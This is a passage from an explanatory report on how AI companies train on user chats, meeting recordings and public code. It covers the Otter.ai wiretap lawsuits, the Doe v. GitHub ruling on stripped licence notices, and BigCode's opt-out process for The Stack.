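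The Anthropic column is still accurate for 2026 on training and the opt-out, and Anthropic still limits how long it keeps chats, though five years is a long limit. The evidence for the other companies is weaker. eChai Ventures' *Is my data used for model training?*, a guide for start-ups, also says that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may train on chats unless users opt out. It does not cover Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, whose policies may have changed since May 2025.

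### Business customers and everyone else

King and colleagues also found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training. OpenAI, for example, opts organisations out unless they explicitly opt in. The researchers call this a two-tiered system, in which paying customers get privacy by default and most consumers either have to ask for it or cannot get it.

The tier depends on the type of contract more than on payment, since subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans pay but are still in the lower tier. Under European law, Anthropic generally acts for its business customers as a processor, handling data on the customer's instructions, and the customer is the controller. For personal accounts, Anthropic is the controller. Business customers also have more bargaining power, and many have promised confidentiality to their own clients, so they would be unlikely to buy a chatbot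 that trained on client files.

There is a case for treating business and individual users differently. A company often holds data about thousands of people who never chose the chatbot, so it should be more careful than someone asking for a recipe. But the type of account doesn't always match the content entered into it. If an employee of a medical supplies firm enters a customer's complaint, the customer has the same interest in it whether the employee uses a business or a personal plan.

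Anthropic has slightly narrowed the gap in protection between individuals and business customers from both sides. Since July 2026, it may link a personal account to an employer's business account if the user signed up with a work email address. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires even organisations that had arranged for the company to keep nothing to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days if they want its most capable models. Anthropic explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The rule concerns safety checks, and by default staff cannot read the stored conversations, so these customers remain much better protected than individuals.

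### Scientists who shared unpublished work

In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether their use of a chatbot or coding tool had helped an AI company make a discovery.

In the first case, Anthropic announced in September that Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence mechanism behind modern gene editing, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic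 suggested.

Anthropic responded in a New York Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If the first claim covers every Claude model, it seems hard to reconcile with terms that let Anthropic train on personal chats, but it may refer only to the model that did the search, or to conversations like the Copenhagen team's. The second claim fits the terms more easily. The discovery may also have been independent, since groups searching similar databases for similar patterns can find the same thing.

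In the second case, OpenAI published a solution on 8 September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been solving closely related problems in a private collaboration. They used several AI models and put their drafts into one of OpenAI's tools, the coding tool Codex. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had had access to his prompts, which he thought were private. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had so quickly reached a result using an approach few others were pursuing, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. He has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

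OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that the company's researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public. By its account, researchers heard rumours on 1 September that two famous problems had been solved, and set their new model to work on the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force, to separate groups of agents. About 88 hours later, one group had a solution. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

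OpenAI has given two answers about whether the pair's data helped train its models. In its post, OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer statement, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. The two statements are compatible if the doubt concerns older prompts or Alpöge's. The firmer statement covers the period that matters most, because the pair made their main breakthrough in mid-August.

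The similar approach could also be explained without a leak. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which was available to anyone who followed the field. With that strategy, the rumour and some 10,000 agents, OpenAI could plausibly have reached its result without the prompts. Outsiders can't confirm this, since only OpenAI can examine what went into its models. The rumour was also valuable, and no training setting could have stopped it because it reached OpenAI without passing through any account.

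The dispute also shows a limit of de-identification. Removing Buckmaster's name from a draft would protect his privacy, but a rival could use the idea in it just as easily. For scientists with unpublished work, the content is what needs protecting, but the usual safeguards for chats mostly protect identity.

### Co-authors who never used the tool

Buckmaster and Alpöge both used the AI tools. But in a larger team, one member may paste a shared draft into a chatbot that a co-author has never used. The second person hasn't seen the pop-up about training and has no account from which to opt out.

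A co-author who sends a draft to collaborators presumably accepts that they will work on it with ordinary tools, such as email and online documents. That understanding may also cover a chatbot that keeps the text confidential, especially where colleagues already use one openly. But if the chatbot company trains on the draft, part of an unpublished idea could end up in a product that rivals use, and few people would think they had agreed to that by sharing a draft with a colleague. By the ordinary standard of consent, the colleague can give up secrecy for their own ideas but not for the co-author's.

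The law gives the co-author little protection. A mathematical argument is hardly personal data, so the right to object doesn't help much. Copyright protects a draft's wording but not its ideas. If the team had agreed to keep the work confidential, that agreement would bind the colleague but rarely the developer, as with the firm's code. Under Anthropic's terms, the colleague should have had permission to paste the argument, which gives the co-author someone to complain to but no control over the training.

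Co-authors can agree at the start of a project to keep unpublished material in business accounts or incognito chats. If one of them learns a year later that a colleague pasted some of it into a chatbot, they can only ask the colleague to delete the chats, and deletion affects only future training.

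## Meeting recorders and laws that require every speaker's consent

The law does little for a co-author whose colleague pastes a shared draft into a chatbot, but it may do much more for someone whose colleague records a video call. Several US states forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. Legislators wrote these laws with telephone taps in mind, but since 2025 people have used them to sue the makers of AI notetakers, which transcribe meetings and may also train on what they capture.

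### Otter.ai's notetaker

The best-known case concerns Otter.ai, a Californian company with more than 25 million users. In February 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom call in which someone else was using Otter. In August he sued the company in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone whose conversations Otter had captured, except account holders and the hosts who authorised its use.

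Otter's Notetaker joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams meeting as an extra participant and sends the conversation to the company, which transcribes it as people speak. Brewer alleges in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) that the tool requests permission only from the host, and only if the host has no Otter account. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting software, it may join without anyone's agreement. Account holders can have Otter notify participants beforehand, but that setting is off by default. Other participants cannot switch the tool off, whereas Read.ai, a competitor, lets anyone in a meeting stop the recording, even without an account.

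Participants can see that a notetaker has joined, but Brewer says he had no reason to think Otter itself would keep his words or train on them. The company's privacy policy disclosed both. Otter trained its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which "may contain Personal Information". It sought explicit permission only for manual review of particular recordings, for example through a box users could tick when rating a transcript.

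Brewer doubts that de-identification works, and NPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reports his complaint that Otter does not publicly explain its method. His doubt is reasonable because people in Anthropic's interview transcripts could be identified from ordinary facts about their work. Other plaintiffs later added a claim that Otter creates voiceprints to recognise the same speaker across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026).

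If these allegations are right, a participant without an account could refuse only by leaving the meeting or persuading the host to remove the tool. The plaintiffs told the court in March 2026 that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants tried to disable it, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026).

### Terms that make the user responsible

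Otter left it to account holders to get other people's consent. Its policy asked users to make sure they had "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and other third parties before sharing their personal information. Anthropic's privacy policy, as revised in July 2026, has a similar clause.

Makers of home cameras do much the same. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, gathered the privacy policies of about 100 brands and closely read those of 20 leading makers of video doorbells and security cameras. They scored each brand on six points, four of them about matters such as data storage and the owner's control. All 20 brands got full marks on those four. The results for bystanders, such as neighbours and visitors, were much worse:

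| Does the policy… | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| acknowledge that the device may capture bystanders' data? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| give bystanders a practical way to learn of the recording and object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues call the brands that mention bystanders a minority, although by their own scores 11 of the 20 clearly do. They quote clauses from ten brands that pass the duty to the owner. Google Nest's begins "You (not Nest) are responsible", and EZVIZ has users warrant that they have the approval of anyone whose information they submit. Few of the companies help owners with this. Liu and colleagues studied only English-language policies from large brands and did not examine how many owners put up a sign or ask visitors for permission.

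Such clauses make some sense because an account holder knows who is coming to the meeting and can speak to them, while the vendor may have only a list of screen names. An employer may also have its own rules about recording. But Otter's software is in the meeting too, so the company could ask everyone itself. It also knows what it does with the recordings. An account holder who has not read the privacy policy would probably ask only, "Do you mind if I record this for notes?", and a colleague who agrees to that has not agreed to the recording's use for training.

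The clause may help the company recover money from a customer who failed to ask, but it doesn't supply the missing consent. ZwillGen, a US law firm, advises companies whose products depend on other people's consent either to obtain it themselves or to make the product unusable without it.

### One-party and all-party rules

The federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one participant's consent, so an account holder who switches on a notetaker has usually satisfied it. But that consent is not enough if someone intercepts the conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Plaintiffs argue that breaking a stricter state law counts as that wrong (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). If courts fully accepted this argument, federal law would also require every speaker's consent in states whose laws already require it.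 The argument's weak point is that the wrong has to be independent of the interception.

Federal law leaves stricter state rules in place. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the states that require every participant's consent include California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most others, including Texas and New York, require only one participant's consent.

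Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, whether or not they are confidential. According to the National Law Review, victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so a single popular product can attract a very large claim.

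Section 631 does not apply to the parties to a conversation, but it can apply to someone a party invites to listen. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and played it to others. A California appeal court found no violation, because a participant cannot secretly listen to a conversation that the other person knows they are in. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen in on a call with her ex-husband. The state's Supreme Court held that he could sue the listener.

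An AI notetaker resembles both a tape recorder and an invited listener. If a court treats it as a tape recorder, Otter is not liable under section 631, but a host who records a confidential call without telling the others could still be liable under section 632.

### When a vendor counts as an outside listener

Courts have used two main tests to decide whether a vendor counts as an outside listener or as part of its customer. Under the extension test, the vendor is an outside listener only if it actually uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is an outside listener if it is able to use the data that way, even if it never does.

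The argument for the capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023). Section 631 has one clause against learning what people say and a separate clause against using it. If a vendor broke the first clause only by using the data, the second would be redundant. The court in *Javier* also pointed out that the *Ribas* judges had not asked what the listener did with what they heard. But a cloud company can reuse almost anything it stores, so a loose version of the test could make vendors liable even if they never use their customers' recordings.

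Plaintiffs have won several early rulings under the capability test. In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), Google supplied software that transcribed calls to other companies' customer service lines. Google argued that it provided only a tool and did not train on the calls, but the court let the case continue (Goodwin, 2025). *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025) concerned an AI voice agent that took a customer's order for a Domino's pizza. The vendor had advertised that its system improved by processing millions of conversations, and a court in northern California treated the vendor as a third party. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a similar result in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analysed customers' calls, which a court in southern California decided in November 2025.

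Vendors have won on other grounds. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found proof only that a vendor could have read a shopper's chat messages, not that it had. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, stresses that difference. The ruling is less useful to notetaker companies because it is hard to transcribe speech in real time without processing its contents.

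Other cases failed because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a claim. In *Lien v. Talkdesk* (February 2025), a judge found that calls to clothing retailers about matters like store hours were not private enough to show such an injury, as Inside Class Actions (2025) reports. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of website tracking in *Popa v. Microsoft* that August. In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello (2025) argued that *Popa* could end the capability theory in federal court, since the ability to misuse data does not itself harm anyone.

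In July 2026, another judge dismissed a version of the complaint in *Thele v. Google*, a case about Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They also could not seek an order to stop the practice because they could turn the features off themselves, which someone in Brewer's position cannot do.

Federal claims face a further obstacle because the Wiretap Act exempts what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), a court in Illinois dismissed a case over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics because transcribing calls was part of the communications service that the vendor sold. The court distinguished cases in which companies used intercepted content for targeted advertising. The ruling leaves open whether courts would treat training like transcription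 or like advertising.

None of these defendants won because a court decided that a company training on private conversations was only a tool.

### The rulings on Otter

The court combined the lawsuits against Otter in October 2025. Otter argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host. It also said the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that they disclosed anything private or that Otter intercepted communications in transit, according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026).

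*Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 3 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded" by Otter's argument about injury. Later that month, Lee allowed the main claims under the Wiretap Act, the California act and Illinois's law on biometric data to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the allegation about training was central. The plaintiffs could argue that Otter was an eavesdropper because they plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them to develop its own products.

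Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to participants' computers and found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026). The plaintiffs may amend their complaint. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the August ruling does not establish that Otter broke the law. Brewer wants the court to order Otter to destroy whatever it collected unlawfully.

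Similar lawsuits have followed. Granola's notetaker captures sound from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A Florida woman who never used Granola sued in July 2026, alleging that someone else's copy had recorded her. The plaintiffs also allege that on some plans Granola trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out, a choice that other participants do not have. Plaintiffs suing over Meta's smart glasses have also added claims on behalf of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

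### Five people on a call

Suppose Ana hosts a confidential call from California and has an account with a notetaker company that trains on recordings. Ben and Carla are also in California, Dev is in Texas, and Ella joins from California ten minutes late. Ana's consent to the recording is normally enough under federal law, but under California law the company should get consent from all five.

| Person | Why their consent matters | How the company could get it |
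|---|---|---|
| Ana | She switches on the tool, but can speak only for herself | Ask at sign-up about recording, and separately about training |
| Ben and Carla | California requires every party's consent | Show each of them a request before recording starts |
| Dev | He is a party to a call with people in California | Show him the same request, wherever he is |
| Ella | She did not hear what Ana told the others | Show her the request before she enters, or pause until she answers |

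Dev's case is the least certain. Ana's consent would be enough under Texas law, but Brewer's proposed California group includes anyone in a meeting hosted in California, wherever they were. If Dev hosted the call from Texas, the Californians could still have a claim. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to calls with California clients recorded by a broker's office in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. However, the court refused damages for past calls. A company that can't be sure where everyone is would be wise to follow the strictest rule for the whole call.

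An announcement might be enough to establish consent to recording, since US courts often accept that people who hear a clear notice and stay on the line have consented. It would probably not establish consent to using the recording for training. In a case against SoundHound, whose AI answers restaurants' phones, a customer argues that she was told the call "will be recorded" but not that another company would use it for its own purposes.

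So the company should ask separately for consent to record and consent to train on the recording. If Carla refuses the recording, Ana has to take notes by hand. If Carla refuses only the training, Ana can still have her transcript, but the company should keep the whole recording out of its training data. If it deleted only Carla's voice, the recording would still include the others repeating and answering what she said. The company should also keep each person's answers private, because if Ana is Ben's manager, Ben may not feel able to refuse in front of her.

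The simplest alternative is for the company not to train on meetings. Paul Hastings, another law firm, advises businesses to write contracts that forbid vendors to train on their data without explicit consent. A vendor bound by such a contract has a much better argument that it is only a tape recorder. Ana would still need the others' agreement to record, but they could give it knowing that the recording was for her notes.

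## Public code: licences, authors and opt-outs

Programmers who publish open-source code want strangers to read, copy and change it, as long as they meet certain conditions. AI companies have trained coding tools on this code, and since 2022 a group of programmers has been arguing in court that the companies ignored those conditions.

### Who has a claim on a repository

A repository is a folder of code with a history of every change and who made it. On GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, the person or organisation that owns a repository chooses its licence and decides whether to publish it. But the owner often holds the copyright in only part of the code. In open-source projects, people whose code the owner has accepted are called contributors, and they generally keep the copyright in what they wrote unless they sign it over. Under GitHub's terms of service, people who add code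 to a licensed repository license it on the same terms and confirm that they have the right to do so.

Contributors sometimes confirm that they have the right to submit code when they don't. If a contributor wrote the code at work, the copyright usually belongs to the employer, who may never have heard of the project. Contributors also copy code from other projects, whose authors have a claim on a repository they may never have seen. And because a repository's history records names and often email addresses, even someone who once corrected a spelling mistake may have rights under data protection law.

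GitHub also has a claim, as the host. Its terms let it store, display and analyse users' code to run its service. Microsoft owns GitHub and is a major investor in OpenAI, so it has an interest in training on the code GitHub hosts.

### What an open-source licence permits

An open-source licence lets other people use and modify code subject to conditions. Judge Eric Miller, in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), describes attribution as one of the most common conditions. It requires anyone who passes on a copy of the code, or something derived from it, to include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. According to the law firm Finnegan, some licences also require anyone who builds on the code to release the result on the same or comparable terms. Programmers call these licences "copyleft" and those that require little beyond attribution "permissive".

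The conditions in public code licences have legal force. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a programmer who wrote model railway software sued a company that had used his files without the credits his licence required. A federal appeals court held that the licence gave permission only if its conditions were met, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright.

It is much less clear how such conditions apply to training. The widely used MIT licence allows almost any use but requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A developer who collects the code for training clearly copies it. The trained model contains no file to attach a notice to, but it may produce, say, twelve lines that closely match the original. Whether that is a substantial portion depends on the program.

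Permissive licences let people use code for any purpose, which is a fairly strong argument that they cover training. But authors who ask for credit instead of money may value it highly, since it brings them reputation and sometimes work. They get nothing in return when a model repeats their code without their names. Copyleft authors lose more, because they shared their code on the understanding that others would share back.

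Some public code has no licence. Its author has let people read it on GitHub, and GitHub's terms let other users copy it within the site, but this doesn't give anyone general permission to use it.

### How Doe v. GitHub reached the appeal court

Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI introduced in mid-2021, suggests code in response to a programmer's prompts. On 3 November 2022, several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California, seeking to represent everyone in their position. They alleged that the companies had trained Copilot on "all available public GitHub repositories" and that it reproduced licensed code without the required notices. They named eleven popular licences, all of which require attribution.

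*Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) points out that the programmers sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against digital piracy, rather than for copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) forbids people to remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, when they know or should know that this will help or hide infringement. US authors generally must register their copyright before suing for infringement, and few programmers register their code, but section 1202(b) doesn't require registration. A successful plaintiff can also claim between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation without proving any loss.

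Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claim, at first with permission to amend it and then, in June 2024, for good. He held that the section applied only where someone had removed the information from an identical copy, and that the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced one. He also dismissed claims of negligence, unfair competition and interference with the programmers' business, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

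Tigar let the programmers keep arguing that the companies had broken the open-source licences as contracts. According to a reader's comment on LWN, a news site for Linux programmers, OpenAI wanted this claim dismissed, arguing that the programmers should have sued for copyright infringement instead. Tigar ruled that they could choose between the two claims.

Other courts had disagreed about whether copies must be identical, so the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear that question before the rest of the case went ahead. *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal, lists the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations among the programmers' supporters.

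### Why the programmers lost

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 16 September 2026. It first had to decide whether the programmers had standing to sue, which requires an actual or threatened injury. The companies accused the programmers of manufacturing their injury by prompting Copilot until it reproduced their code. But the programmers' complaint included "essentially verbatim" copies of their code and alleged that the problem would grow with larger models, and the panel found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of harm.

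The programmers then lost over the meaning of "remove". Judge Miller wrote that, by their own account, Copilot produces the code that its training makes statistically most likely to come next. The panel concluded that this output is a new work, which never contained a notice for anyone to remove. A similar work with no notice is therefore not enough for a claim under section 1202. The author must allege that someone "removed or altered CMI [copyright management information] from copies of existing protected works", in a passage quoted by CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026).

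CCIA, a technology industry association, supported the companies but describes the limits of the ruling fairly. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and AI-generated code can still lead to liability. The result might be different for a coding agent that finds a file online, copies most of it into a project and leaves out the header with the author's name, since that agent would have started from an existing copy.

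The programmers also argued that the companies removed notices from the code while preparing it for training, before Copilot produced anything. The panel refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it, which in an appeal usually means that a party did not raise an argument properly or in time.

This was probably their better argument, because the code certainly had the notices when the companies collected it. Bersh thinks that training a language model necessarily separates works from their copyright information, which puts training in plain conflict with the wording of section 1202. Still, a future plaintiff would need to show that the company knew, or should have known, that removing the notices would help or hide infringement. If the training is lawful, the plaintiff would have to point to infringement in what the model later produces.

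### The arguments about attribution

In their reply to the companies, the programmers' lawyers argue that open source depends on property rights, because authors can share their work freely only if they can enforce the conditions (Saveri, Young and colleagues, *Appellants' Reply Brief*, 2025). They say the companies copied billions of lines of code, deleted the notices and then sold a product that gives the code to millions of users. They compare the warning that copyright will stifle AI to earlier pleas from railways, which wanted immunity from lawsuits over accidents, and from file-sharing networks.

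OpenAI has signed licensing deals with News Corp, the Associated Press and Reddit, which shows that AI companies can pay for some of their data. Similar deals would be harder to make for code on GitHub, because a company can negotiate with one publisher much more easily than with millions of programmers, many of whom would be hard to find. The deals also show that companies seek agreement from large organisations without asking a programmer who wrote one small library.

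The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group that often opposes large technology companies, took the companies' side. EFF (2025) argued that the programmers' reading would create a new right of attribution, which copyright owners could use against people who had done nothing unlawful. McSherry and Noble (2025) stressed in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* that the law refers to removing information from "works" and "copies of works", which makes sense only for works that already exist.

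Their main concern is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. They list cases in which courts found a use fair even though someone had left out copyright information:

- A games company took apart Sega's code to learn how to make compatible cartridges.
- Search engines showed small versions of other people's pictures.
- The band Green Day used altered street art in a video.
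- A school choir sang an arrangement that included parts of a copyrighted song.

McSherry and Noble argue that, under the programmers' theory, all of these people could have faced a second lawsuit. Many would have settled because of the damages at stake, even if they would have won in the end. EFF warns that some law firms already make a business of such threats.

This is a good argument against treating every missing notice as a violation. It has less force against the programmers' position, since they say they don't want a general right of attribution and object only to the companies stripping notices from copies. The Sega case comes closest to training, because the engineers necessarily stripped the notices while studying the code. But they were studying it to learn how a console worked, and Sega had not offered its code to the public in exchange for credit.

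Courts disagree about whether fair use is a defence to section 1202. A California judge held in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) that it is, and Bersh cites an earlier New Jersey decision that held it is not. If more courts follow *Kadrey*, people who quote or remix would have less to fear, so courts could take authors' complaints about stripped notices more seriously.

EFF welcomed the ruling as "a big win" for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Programmers who use Copilot may well agree, but those who sued won only the right to be heard.

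### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a company needs permission to train on public code, despite CCIA's headline that the court "saves AI training". The programmers never alleged infringement, so the judges had no reason to decide whether the training was fair use. They also did not decide whether open-source licences allow training, or whether removing notices before training breaks the law.

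Two contract claims remain. The programmers say that GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI broke the open-source licences by reproducing code without attribution. They also say that GitHub broke its own terms of service, which do not let it sell users' code, by in effect selling that code through Copilot.

Neither claim would directly give authors a right to be asked before training. If the programmers won both, a court might order the companies to provide attribution or to stop a particular use of the code. The money they could recover might be limited, because Judge Tigar has dismissed the requests for punitive damages and for the companies' unfair gains.

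GitHub has a partial technical answer. According to the National Law Review, some coding tools can block suggestions that duplicate public code, or show the user where a matching passage comes from so that they can check the licence. This shifts the duty of attribution to Copilot's users, who may be liable if they ignore a licence. The feature can only find matches, and a licence notice that the model generates is no substitute because, as Bersh notes, it is typically a prediction of what text usually appears there. A GitHub researcher found that Copilot once suggested beginning an empty file with a text that had appeared more than 700,000 times in training.

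### The Stack

In October 2022, the same autumn the programmers filed their suit, an open research project called BigCode published The Stack, a dataset of public code. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led the project, which tried to collect code with more care for its authors. It used licences to decide which code to include and gave authors a way to have theirs removed.

The first version of The Stack, BigCode's dataset of public code, had about three terabytes of code in 30 programming languages, under 18 licences that BigCode considered permissive. Three of those licences turned out to be weak copyleft licences, which require people to share changes to the licensed files. BigCode removed these in the next version and expanded the dataset to cover 193 permissive licences and 358 languages.

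Filtering by licence respects an author's choice, but it doesn't show whether the author's conditions were met. Permissive licences still require attribution, so BigCode recorded which repository each file came from. In 2023 it released StarCoder, a model trained on the dataset, along with a search tool that lets users check whether generated code matches anything in the training data. Licence labels can also be wrong. A repository marked MIT may include a file copied from a copyleft project, and the file's author never agreed to the MIT terms.

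BigCode gave authors a separate tool, "Am I in The Stack?", where they could enter a GitHub username and see which of that account's repositories were in the dataset. To have them removed, they opened a request on GitHub from that account, which also showed that the request came from its owner. BigCode left the code out of version 1.1 for requests received by 15 November 2022, and out of version 1.2 for requests received by 9 February 2023.

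BigCode released The Stack v2 in 2024, along with the StarCoder2 models, and the earlier versions are now mainly of historical interest. The code came from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and covered more than 600 programming languages. BigCode also loosened the licence filter, keeping files for which it found no licence as well as permissively licensed ones. That made the opt-out more important, because an author who never chose a licence has given no general permission to copy.

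For version 2, BigCode used the social network X to announce the planned training and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to object. It then removed 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 source files, that belonged to 91 users and organisations. This was a tiny share of the many millions of repositories the dataset drew on. Perhaps few authors minded, but many probably never heard of The Stack. An author who had stopped using GitHub or didn't follow AI news had little chance of finding out in time.

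Removal also had limits:

- **Forks:** A fork is another user's copy of a repository. It belongs to a different account, so a request from the original author did not cover it.
- **Copied files:** BigCode kept one copy of files that appeared in many places. If it credited that copy to somebody else's repository, the author's request could miss it.
- **Downloads:** People who had downloaded an earlier version still had the code. The terms of access required them to move to the latest version, but BigCode had no practical way to check.
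- **Trained models:** A later request did not affect StarCoder, or any other model already trained on the data.
- **The archive:** Leaving code out of The Stack did not delete it from Software Heritage, which has its own procedure for removals.

BigCode still did considerably more for authors than Copilot's makers did. It published the dataset, so authors could check whether their code was in it, and it honoured objections without asking for reasons. People whose code went into Copilot had to infer this from the tool's output or the companies' statements.

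### When a contributor objects and the owner does not

Both the lawsuit and The Stack work best for people who own a whole repository. Suppose Tom owns a small calendar program released under the MIT licence, and Priya once added forty lines that read dates in different formats. Tom is happy for anyone to train on the program, but Priya isn't.

| Route | What Tom can do as owner | What Priya can do alone |
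|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | Enforce it for his own code | Enforce it for her forty lines, but not add a ban on training |
| Claim that someone removed a notice | Sue if he can show removal from a copy | Sue on the same terms, if the notice covers her |
| Contract claim in *Doe v. GitHub* | Possibly benefit, if the programmers win | Possibly benefit, if a court treats her as a party to the licence |
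| The Stack | Have the whole repository removed | Have repositories under her own account removed, but not Tom's |
| The repository itself | Delete it or make it private | Ask Tom to take out her lines |

The licence gives Priya the least, because she agreed to it when she offered Tom the code. She can't easily withdraw that permission from people who have followed its terms. She may not even get credit, because the copyright notice in a small project often names only the owner. A company that attributed the code correctly would then print only Tom's name. Priya's name appears only in the history of changes, which the licence doesn't require anyone to copy.

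The Stack's search tool would not help Priya much either. If she typed in her username, she would see her own repositories, but Tom's program would be listed under his. Version 2's request form also mentioned an account's commits (its recorded changes) and its comments on GitHub. Priya could object to the use of these, but BigCode treated them separately from the files, so her forty lines would apparently have stayed in the dataset as part of Tom's program.

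Tom could also opt out, and BigCode would then remove Priya's lines even if she were proud to have them in an open model. In both cases the owner's choice decides what happens to everyone's code. This is convenient, and the owner has often done most of the work, but the rule doesn't follow from who holds the copyright.

Open-source projects sometimes apply a stricter rule to themselves when they change licences. If Tom wanted to move his program from a copyleft licence to a commercial one, he would generally need the agreement of everyone whose code was still in it, including Priya, or have to rewrite their parts. Large projects have spent months tracking down old contributors for this reason. It would be odd for Priya to have a veto over a new licence but no say over training, although people building a dataset from millions of repositories could not consult contributors in the same way.

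BigCode could have gone further without asking everyone. Git, the software that records changes, can usually show who last edited each line, so a developer could check every file for lines by people who had opted out. Removing only Priya's forty lines would probably break Tom's program and leave a poor example to learn from. Removing the whole file would respect her wishes but override Tom's. A reasonable compromise would be to drop a file when people who objected wrote a large share of it, and keep it when they only fixed a line or two. If Priya's date reader had its own file, that file would be left out and the rest of the calendar would stay in.

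## GitHub Copilot sessions in an employer's code

The lawsuit over Copilot concerns code that its authors published. Programmers also use Copilot on private code, much of which belongs to their employers. Since April 2026, GitHub's terms have let the company train on those sessions too, unless the programmer opts out or an exclusion applies.

### The April 2026 policy

Copilot's first models were trained on public data and hand-made code samples. In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would also train on interaction data from its individual plans, Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opted out. Anyone who had already stopped GitHub from using their data for product improvement stayed opted out. According to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, students and teachers are exempt. In October, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code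 review* listed the same default for those three plans and a newer individual plan, Max.

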